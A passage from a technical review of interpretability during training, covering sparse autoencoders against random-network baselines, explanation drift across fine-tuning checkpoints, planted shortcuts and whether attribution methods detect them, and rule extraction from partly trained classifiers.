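What did differ was the variety of tokens that activated a feature. If a share $p_i$ of a feature's total activation falls on token $i$, its token entropy is

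$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A feature that is active only on the word "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens even in late layers, but the labels could be much more abstract. For example, one feature in a re-randomised model was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, but its label began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority".

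High entropy alone doesn't show learning, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its features responded to many tokens with no consistent pattern, so their labels were useless. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and whose labels predicted when they would be active. A developer comparing checkpoints would learn more from counting these features than from the average interpretability score.

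### Structure that a random network preserves

The SAEs weren't necessarily wrong about the random networks. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ is a mostly empty list of strengths and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same few features are still active, but their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues found that this also roughly holds for small random networks with ReLU, and that such networks may even make their inputs look sparser. An SAE that finds a "papers" feature in a random model may have correctly detected that the model preserves information about the input word, but training didn't create that feature. Biderman and colleagues consider it an open problem to distinguish patterns in the input,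 the network's processing of them, and structure that exists mainly in researchers' minds.

Interpretability measures separate trained from random models more clearly in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word, and a random network will pass on information about that word. A knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, has no token of its own and needn't be rare. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random language models with a single layer. This fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. A score that separates trained from random models in a small experiment therefore may not do so in a large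 model.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE can also score well without having learned much itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. One type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. If fine-tuning adds a behaviour that appears only on a narrow kind of prompt, the corresponding feature will be rare in general text, and an SAE with good reconstruction could easily miss it.

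They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, while holding some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. In one, the dictionary directions never changed. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely determined when each feature would be active.

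| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Best partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the random SAEs did, because no single one achieved all four. The SAE with fixed directions scored 0.69 on detecting concepts but only 0.55 on changing facts. The one with restricted directions scored 0.73 on changing facts but 0.66 on detecting concepts. Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts.

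The SAE with restricted directions also had plenty of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The SAE with fixed directions is therefore the better null, and it fell well short on explained variance and on changing facts. But the gap in interpretability was only 0.03, so a high score is not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

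After 5 per cent of an SAE's training, its reconstruction was already close to its final quality, but most dictionary directions were still near their random starting points. This matters directly for comparing checkpoints. If much of the dictionary stays near its starting point, that would help explain why Paulo and Belrose found so few shared features in SAEs that started from different random weights.

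An SAE can beat a random baseline and still offer no advantage over a simpler tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect 113 properties of text, using either SAE features or ordinary activations. They simulated a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance, and gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAEs also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and poor-quality data sets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

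### Neurons left over from early training

Even a feature that training did create may no longer do anything useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond mainly to one class. Researchers measure this preference with a selectivity index,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on the others. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

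Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a multiple of the average selectivity index to the loss, so that training would either discourage or encourage selectivity. In a network trained on small photographs, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. On a harder data set, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

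Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, explained where these neurons come from by following a larger network, ResNet-50, through training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It stayed high in the last layers, while in the early and middle layers it fell rapidly over the next few epochs, but some remained. Switching off the selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage early in training than later. Switching off random neurons in those layers did even more damage at every stage.

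To test whether the early peak mattered, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity at different times. A penalty from the start made the final network significantly worse, but a penalty from epoch 5 onwards had little effect. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost linearly, so its later layers can use crude class signals from the earlier ones, but they haven't established the mechanism. Their result is hard to reconcile with that of Leavitt and Morcos, whose smaller networks did well with selectivity suppressed. The size of the network or the difficulty of the data may explain the difference.

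A comparison with the untrained network would have correctly shown that training produced the selective neurons, but not that the finished network made little use of them. Null models therefore have to be combined with interventions. A developer who finds a new feature at one checkpoint should repeat the intervention at later ones, because the feature's role can change.

### Null models for a fine-tuning run

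A random network is too weak a null model for most questions about fine-tuning. The base model has already learned a great deal, so explanations of a fine-tuned checkpoint can differ from those of a random network even if fine-tuning changed nothing. The natural comparison is the base model, which the developer already has. In Yona and Greenfeld's experiment, the explanation of the network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs, so the focus on the espresso must have come from fine-tuning.

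Fine-tuning a classifier often begins by adding a new output layer with random weights. Attributions at step 0 then explain an arbitrary output. One solution is to train only the new layer on top of the unchanged base model and use the result as the null model.

To tell whether a change is due to the content of the training data, a developer also needs a run on harmless data, like the placebo that Ciaperoni and colleagues used. The two runs should start from the same base model and match in the number and format of examples, the training objective, the number of steps and, with LoRA, the size of the added matrices. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small models can learn to repair errors in their own code, matched its placebo in objective, amount of data and number of steps. The study also checked that the fine-tuned weights were in use. With the same random seed, the model's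 output had to differ from the base model's when the added weights were on and match it byte for byte when they were off. Without this check, a developer might mistake a loading error for evidence that fine-tuning had no effect.

Suppose the word "guaranteed" receives 5 per cent of the attribution in the base model, 30 per cent after fine-tuning on the suspect data and 12 per cent after an equal run on harmless data. Its share rises by 25 percentage points with the suspect data and 7 with the harmless data, so the suspect data may explain the 18-point difference. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether that difference is more than chance variation.

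Total explanation drift can't be subtracted in this way. Both runs could drift equally far from the base model in different directions, so the difference would be zero even if their explanations had little in common. It is better to compare the two runs with each other at the same step, as well as each with the base model.

A matched run roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and it requires data that the developer has good reason to think is harmless. If only part of the data is suspect, the developer can replace that part with an equal number of vetted examples. For a classifier, the developer can instead keep the inputs and shuffle the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did. This removes any real connection between input and label, but the network then has to memorise its examples, which may change it more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

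## How input attributions change during fine-tuning, and whether they reveal shortcuts

A developer can compute attributions at every checkpoint and plot how they change. The plot might show when a model begins to rely consistently on the same evidence, and the attributions might show whether that evidence is a shortcut. Few researchers have tracked attributions through a whole fine-tuning run, but many more have planted shortcuts and tested whether attributions reveal them.

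### Measuring explanation drift

Dhayalkar measures drift on the normalised scores described earlier. If $E_t(x)_j$ is the gradient-times-input score of token $j$ in input $x$ after epoch $t$, the token's share of the total is

$$\tilde{E}_t(x)_j = \frac{|E_t(x)_j|}{\sum_k |E_t(x)_k|}$$

The drift for one input compares its shares at neighbouring epochs, and the drift for the model, $D_t$, is the average over all reference inputs $P$:

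$$d_t(x) = 1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x), \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big), \qquad D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} d_t(x)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. Suppose the words of "slow but very charming" have shares of 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 after one epoch, and 0.35, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45 after the next. "Slow" and "charming" have swapped first and second place, so each has moved by one rank. For $n$ tokens without ties, where token $j$ moves by $r_j$ ranks,

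$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j r_j^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(1+1)}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

and the drift is 0.2. A drift of 0 means that the order is the same, 1 means that the two orders are unrelated, and 2 means that the order has reversed completely.

Drift depends only on the order of the tokens, so it can be zero even when the evidence changes greatly. If "charming" is already in first place and its share rises from 45 to 90 per cent while the other words keep their order, the drift is zero. Drift also depends on the length of the input. In a sentence of 20 tokens, about the average for SST-2, swapping the top two gives a drift of only 0.0015, the same as swapping the two least important. Moving a word from last place to first gives a drift of 0.29, but a general reshuffling of words that hardly matter can give the same value. Cosine similarity, which Dhayalkar mentions as an alternative,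 gives more weight to the largest shares and would probably be better for finding shortcuts.

### A stabilization point set by its own definition

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on SST-2 and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each run lasted five epochs, and Dhayalkar repeated it with three random seeds. A second set of runs used training data with a planted shortcut. The stabilization point was epoch 3.0 in all eight settings.

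| Model and task | Accuracy at epoch 3 | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at epoch 3, planted shortcut | Peak accuracy, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.1 | 88.9 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.2 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 88.8 |

Steadily falling drift is enough to produce this result. With drifts of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08, for example, the median is 0.15 and the averages of neighbouring values are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.09, so epoch 3 is the first to reach the threshold. Even if drift doesn't fall at every step, the result is always epoch 3 when the first drift is the largest and the last is the smallest.

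The stabilization point also depends on the planned length of the run. In a ten-epoch run with steadily falling drift, the same formula always gives epoch 6. Two runs could therefore be identical for their first five epochs and still have different stabilization points because one continued for longer.

The results show only that attributions in these models changed most at the start of fine-tuning and less later. This is unsurprising, since the weights of a pretrained model often change fastest early in fine-tuning, and many training schedules shrink the step size towards the end. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping near the point where attributions stabilize could make a model more robust, but didn't test the models on data that differed from the training set.

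### Attributions in other training runs

Explanations can stabilise during training without being good. In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues trained classifiers on small pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles. They computed attributions during training with GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. They measured the overall size and entropy of the attributions. The attributions became less uncertain during training, but the trends in size and entropy were unrelated to how well the network generalised. The GradCAM values were too volatile to give significant results.

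The choice of attribution method can affect which network seems more stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three pretrained image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. They kept most of each network frozen for the first ten epochs, then unfroze its deeper layers for the next ten. They compared the attribution maps from epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. This ensured that no map changed because a network had corrected a mistake.

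The main measure divides the area both maps highlight by the area at least one highlights. If each map marks 100 squares and they share 82, the overlap is 82/118, or about 0.69. The two attribution methods, LayerCAM and GradCAM++, are variants of GradCAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a layer separately, while GradCAM++ gives each of the layer's feature maps a single weight.

| Network | Accuracy at epoch 19 | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, GradCAM++ |
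|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does when measured with GradCAM++. The methods disagreed most on InceptionV3's maps of COVID-19 cases, where the overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method. They argue that relying on one well-chosen method doesn't solve the problem, because there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to networks.

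Their results are less chaotic than this suggests, since ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. A developer can have more confidence in a change that several methods detect. It is hard to say whether an overlap of 0.69 is low without knowing how much the maps differ between neighbouring epochs late in training, when little else is changing.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compared image networks with records of where people looked. It reports that freezing a vision transformer's backbone also changed which image regions the model focused on. The model with the trainable backbone was more accurate on test images, but the one with the frozen backbone may have given more stable and meaningful explanations.

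### Attributions that change while the answers stay the same

Part of the drift may come from the classification layer, even if the rest of the network is frozen. This layer multiplies the incoming activations by a list of weights for each class, which gives one raw score, or logit, per class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $a$ is the list of activations and $w_c$ the weights for class $c$, adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights has no effect on the probabilities:

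$$\frac{e^{(w_c + v)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k + v)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{v \cdot a}\,e^{w_c \cdot a}}{e^{v \cdot a}\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot a}}$$

Adding the same vector to every class's weights can completely change the attributions without changing the probabilities. Suppose the activations are (1, 1), with weights (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The logits are 2 and 1, and the first activation gets all the credit for "cat". Adding (−2, 3) to both weight vectors gives (0, 3) and (−2, 4). The logits become 3 and 2, so the probabilities are the same, but the second activation now gets all the credit for "cat".

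Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Probe* that attributions in a real image network can differ even when predictions are the same. They arranged pictures from different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the picture of that class. Two classification layers that always gave identical predictions scored 65.7 and 11.9 per cent.

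The loss used to train the layer also made a large difference. Softmax training leaves the shared vector undetermined, but binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, determines it. Switching to binary cross-entropy raised the LRP score from 52 to 92 per cent on one frozen network and from 19 to 51 per cent on another. Gairola and colleagues found that how this last layer was trained affected attributions more than how the network was pretrained.

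The shared vector may change during the run, which can affect comparisons between checkpoints. The gradient of the softmax loss has no component along this vector, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, gradually shrinks it, and optimisers that scale each parameter's step separately can also change it. Two runs with different starting weights can therefore have different attributions for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

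Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because the shared vector cancels out. In the example, the first activation contributes 2 to the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit, and the second contributes −1, both before and after the change.

### Following a language model's mistakes

Differences between logits are also useful for explaining why a language model chose a wrong token. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, look for the first token at which an answer goes wrong and for an alternative that would have put it right. They then use a version of LRP to attribute the difference

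$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

to the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far. A positive score means that a token favours the mistake. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt had almost no influence against the mistake. In a model with 4 billion parameters, it had a clear negative score.

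Tan and colleagues applied this to the published checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model trained to reason before it answers. They collected prompts where the model broke an instruction at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning. They tracked the same token pairs across eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, one from after preference training, and three from reinforcement learning.

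The preference for the wrong tokens fell steadily. The attributions changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Most of the change in both periods came from the user's request and the answer so far, which supported the mistake less. The instruction's influence shifted more evenly. Preference training pushed all three further towards the right token, and reinforcement learning made only a modest difference.

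There are two reasons for caution. Tan and colleagues chose prompts that the model failed at step 1,000, so some improvement at later checkpoints would be likely even if the model had changed at random. Starting with failures from a late checkpoint and following them backwards would show how much of the trend comes from this selection. LRP scores also roughly add up to the quantity they explain, so their total should fall when $\Delta\ell$ does. The breakdown between the instruction, the request and the answer is more informative, because the fall could have come from any of them.

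The method also covers only some failures. Tan and colleagues required that the alternative token actually correct the answer, and in their tests on other models, only 17 to 41 per cent of failures met this and their other conditions. Input attributions explained most of these cases in instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, but left many mistakes in mathematics unexplained. For example, after "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$", a model wrote the digit 0 instead of 1, an arithmetic error that no word in the prompt caused. Where the attributions did work, Tan and colleagues could check them by masking the highest-scoring tokens. Masking about two was enough, on average, to prevent the mistake.

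### Planting a shortcut and watching for it

With an ordinary data set, nobody knows for certain what evidence the model should be using, so researchers add a shortcut themselves. In Dhayalkar's second experiment, each training sentence had an 80 per cent chance of starting with an artificial token that indicated its label. The validation sentences had no such tokens. Dhayalkar took 200 training examples that contained one and measured its average share of the attribution,

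$$M_t = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{x} \tilde{E}_t(x)_{s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the position of the planted token. In the run that Dhayalkar presents as representative, this share rose to a peak near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high.

The result shows that a known token's share of attribution can be tracked, but not that explanation drift would reveal an unknown one. Dhayalkar computed the drift on validation sentences, none of which contained the planted token. Finding the token required the second measure, which only works if one knows which token to look for. The experiment also lacks a control in which the same tokens appear at random. An unfamiliar token at the start of every sentence might attract attribution even if it were unrelated to the label.

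Accuracy also gave some indication of the shortcut. Peak accuracy on the clean validation sentences was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in the runs without planted tokens. But a developer with only the contaminated data would have no such run for comparison.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which the network's accuracy proves that it uses the shortcut. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They altered every picture with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. A network that ignores the alteration should be right about half the time. If a network reaches 95 per cent accuracy, nearly all of its success must come from the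 altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should fall there too.

Of the 100 trained networks, 70 scored above 95 per cent. No attribution method consistently placed its scores in the altered region of the picture. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes by including and leaving out different combinations of parts. It gave the altered region 69 per cent of the attribution on average, but that region covered 40 per cent of the picture, so a random map would have given it 40 per cent.

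Zhou and colleagues also computed attributions at intermediate epochs. As accuracy rises in this experiment, the network must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise too. It rose clearly when SHAP was used on watermarks, but the rise was very mild or noisy for the other methods and alterations. These networks started from random weights, so the evidence they used should have changed more than it does in most fine-tuning runs. A flat attribution curve is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't begun to use a shortcut.

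Part of the difficulty is that a network can use the absence of a cue. If only positive pictures have a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is good evidence for a negative label, but the attribution methods were worse at marking the empty corner than the watermark. The methods found subtle alterations no more easily than obvious ones, though developers most need help finding the subtle ones.

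Shortcuts in text can be easier to find, because they often consist of one or two words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments. In some data sets a single token indicated the label, while in others a combination of two tokens or their order did. They trained BERT and an older kind of recurrent network on a mixture of original and altered texts. On texts where only the added tokens predicted the label, both models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, which few developers would notice.

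Small details of the attribution method strongly affected whether it ranked the planted tokens first. Some popular versions did badly even with simple shortcuts. The length of the gradient vector at each word worked very well for BERT, though earlier researchers had considered it too crude. In one review, the word "eastwood" received the highest score by this measure and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer checking whether the model had learned to associate an actor with a label would have reached opposite conclusions from the two methods.

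Both groups recommend testing methods on a planted shortcut before relying on them. For fine-tuning, this means adding a known cue to a copy of the training data, making a short trial run on that copy, and checking that the cue's share of the attribution rises. The cue should resemble the suspected problem, because a method that detects a watermark may still miss blur.

Attribution can also reflect how strong a shortcut is. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained the same small network on 17 versions of a dataset, with a coloured patch on anything from none to all of the dog pictures. Their method scores regions of the training images, and as the patch became more common, a larger share of the top-scoring pixels fell inside it.

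### Cues that stand out for other reasons

A high attribution score on a suspicious cue may have nothing to do with training. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared networks trained to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. In the first set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the label. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it did not help. The third set had no watermarks.

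The first group of networks clearly learned the shortcut. The figures below are AUCs multiplied by 100, so guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Tested with the cue | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark predicts the label | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark is uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

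Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. Adding a watermark to a test picture raised this ratio sharply with all five attribution methods they tried, even in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while the kind of training data explained at most 3 per cent. The attribution maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, as some did in the earlier tests on random networks.

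A network may respond to an uninformative watermark because it has to discount the watermark to classify the animal underneath. This might apply to the networks trained with random watermarks, but it can't explain the high scores in networks trained without any. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the scores, as Dhayalkar does, so signed attributions might have separated the groups better.

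The famous examples of attribution exposing a shortcut should be re-examined. In one, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, and researchers found that the classifier recognised horses partly by that watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and got the same kind of highlight whether or not the network had learned to use the watermark.

Comparing checkpoints partly solves this problem. If the reference inputs stay the same, a watermark's visual prominence can't by itself make its attribution rise between the base model and epoch 3. But the effect of learning was so small in these experiments that a developer would have to average over many inputs to see it, rather than rely on a few striking heat maps.

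### Whether people find the bugs

Even an accurate attribution map helps only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a data set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Their network learned to distinguish the backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without animals, and the attribution maps emphasised the background. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained on these pictures can also do well using the animals alone, so a map that marks the bird isn't necessarily wrong.

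Adebayo and colleagues showed such maps to 54 people, who rated whether they would recommend each model for sale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but they relied mainly on its visibly wrong predictions rather than on the maps.

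Attributions were little help in finding the wrong labels themselves. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, then compared the attribution maps for mislabelled pictures with maps for the same pictures from a network trained on the correct labels. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so the maps would have given someone inspecting the training data no reason to pick out the mislabelled pictures.

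These participants saw pictures that contained the shortcut, but a developer who doesn't suspect a hospital tag may never think to look at X-rays that have one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested what happens when the shortcut is unknown. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class that had it in training. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10 per cent.

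They then compared attribution maps in three ways. The figures are for the tag on hand X-rays, on the same similarity scale.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Both networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
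| Both networks' maps of the same tagged image | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the maps mark the tag, which helps a developer who already suspects it. The last row shows the risk of a false alarm. The normal network ignores the tag, yet its maps of tagged images look moderately similar to those of the spurious network. With blur, none of the methods worked reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

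The middle row matters most for unknown shortcuts. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps of untagged images look much alike, so nothing would seem wrong. With the other two methods, the maps differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that attributions fail here, and a difference alone wouldn't reveal a tag that isn't in the image. But the figures don't show whether the maps of two normal networks would differ just as much. If they would differ less, an unusually large difference on untagged images could at least prompt a closer look.

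In a second study, 200 people rated models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned half of them about possible shortcuts. They tried a smoothed version of gradient attribution and two other kinds of explanation. One was a concept test, which measures how strongly a concept that a person chooses, such as "tag", affects the prediction. The other ranked the training examples that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

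| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Smoothed gradients | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept test led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been given a warning. Without a warning, all three explanations made people somewhat less enthusiastic about the model than those who saw only predictions. The concept test names the shortcut and gives it a number, whereas people have to work out for themselves what the highlighted area of a heat map means.

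### Searching the whole data set for candidates

Patterns are easy to miss when inspecting one image at a time, so some newer methods combine attributions from many inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents OSCAR, which divides every image into blocks and ranks them by attribution. It then compares the average rankings of three models and statistically tests whether chance could explain the differences. The same approach could compare a base model, a fine-tuned checkpoint and a placebo. It suits shortcuts that always appear in the same place, such as a hospital tag in the corner. For a word that can appear anywhere in a sentence, scores would need to be grouped by word instead of position.

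Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can also miss shortcuts that existed before fine-tuning. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head in a pretrained image model that responded to text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. It did so in 123 images before fine-tuning, and in 121 of the same images after full fine-tuning. The overall share of images affected rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent. The annotations were correlated with disease in the training data, so fine-tuning created no pressure to remove this behaviour. In such a case, explanation drift could be close to zero, and a developer would have to look at the attributions themselves to find the shortcut.

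Once there is a list of candidate cues, the model's answers can show which ones it relies on. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, uses training examples that contain a cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. A model that relies on the cue will often get these wrong in a predictable direction. If $b(x) = 1$ means that text $x$ contains the cue, $y_k$ is the label it suggests and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, the error rate to measure is

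$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b(x) = 1,\; y \ne y_k)$$

and the comparison is with the corresponding rate for texts without the cue. Suppose a training set has 200 negative reviews that mention a popular director and 2,000 that don't. If the model calls 30 per cent of the first group positive and only 8 per cent of the second, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Following this gap from checkpoint to checkpoint requires only the model's predictions, so it avoids the disagreements between attribution methods.

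The director might still appear mainly in reviews that are hard to classify for other reasons. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison as a first screening, then tests the remaining cues on altered versions of the texts. The screening also requires enough counterexamples. If every review that mentions the director is positive, there are none, and the developer has to write some or remove the name from existing reviews and see whether the model's answer changes.

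## Rules extracted from a network while it is still learning

An attribution score can show that a word mattered, but not how the network combined it with the rest of the input. A rule such as "urgent if the message mentions an outage" states that combination, and anyone can check it against every reference input. Rules extracted at successive checkpoints might therefore show a network changing its strategy. Most of the evidence comes from networks, many of them tiny, that were trained from random weights.

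### Fidelity, accuracy and what a debugger wants

*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) describes the four measures researchers usually use to judge extracted rules. Fidelity is the rules' agreement with the network. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify test examples the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

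Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network gets a test example wrong, because a rule can't match both the network's answer and the correct one. Zhou calls this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma and resolves it by choosing between the two according to the rules' purpose. Rules meant to serve as an accurate, readable classifier don't need fidelity, because the network is only a tool for finding good rules. Someone trying to understand the network should ignore accuracy, and should even worry if the rules are more accurate than the network, because such rules can't fully describe how it works.

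The conflict has a simple limit. Where the rules and the network agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can separate their accuracies:

$$|A_{\text{rules}} - A_{\text{network}}| \le 1 - F$$

If a half-trained network is 60 per cent accurate, rules with a fidelity of 95 per cent, meaning they agree with the network on 95 per cent of inputs, must have an accuracy between 55 and 65 per cent. These inaccurate rules are useful to a developer debugging the run because they faithfully reproduce what the network has got wrong.

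### A small tree at three checkpoints

Suppose a company fine-tunes a classifier to mark support messages as urgent. The correct label is "urgent" whenever a message reports an outage, but urgent messages also tend to contain exclamation marks. The developer has 100 reference inputs and counts how many of each kind the network labels urgent.

| Message | Number | Correct label | Called urgent, step 100 | Called urgent, step 500 | Called urgent, step 2,000 |
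|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, exclamation mark | 30 | Urgent | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Outage, no exclamation mark | 20 | Urgent | 2 | 12 | 19 |
| No outage, exclamation mark | 10 | Not urgent | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Neither | 40 | Not urgent | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At each checkpoint, the developer fits a small decision tree to the network's answers rather than to the correct labels. The tree can split messages only on outages and exclamation marks, and it gives each resulting group the network's most common answer for that group.

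| Step | Extracted tree | Fidelity | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Urgent if there is an exclamation mark | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| 500 | Urgent if there is an outage or an exclamation mark | 86% | 90% | 84% |
| 2,000 | Urgent if there is an outage | 98% | 100% | 98% |

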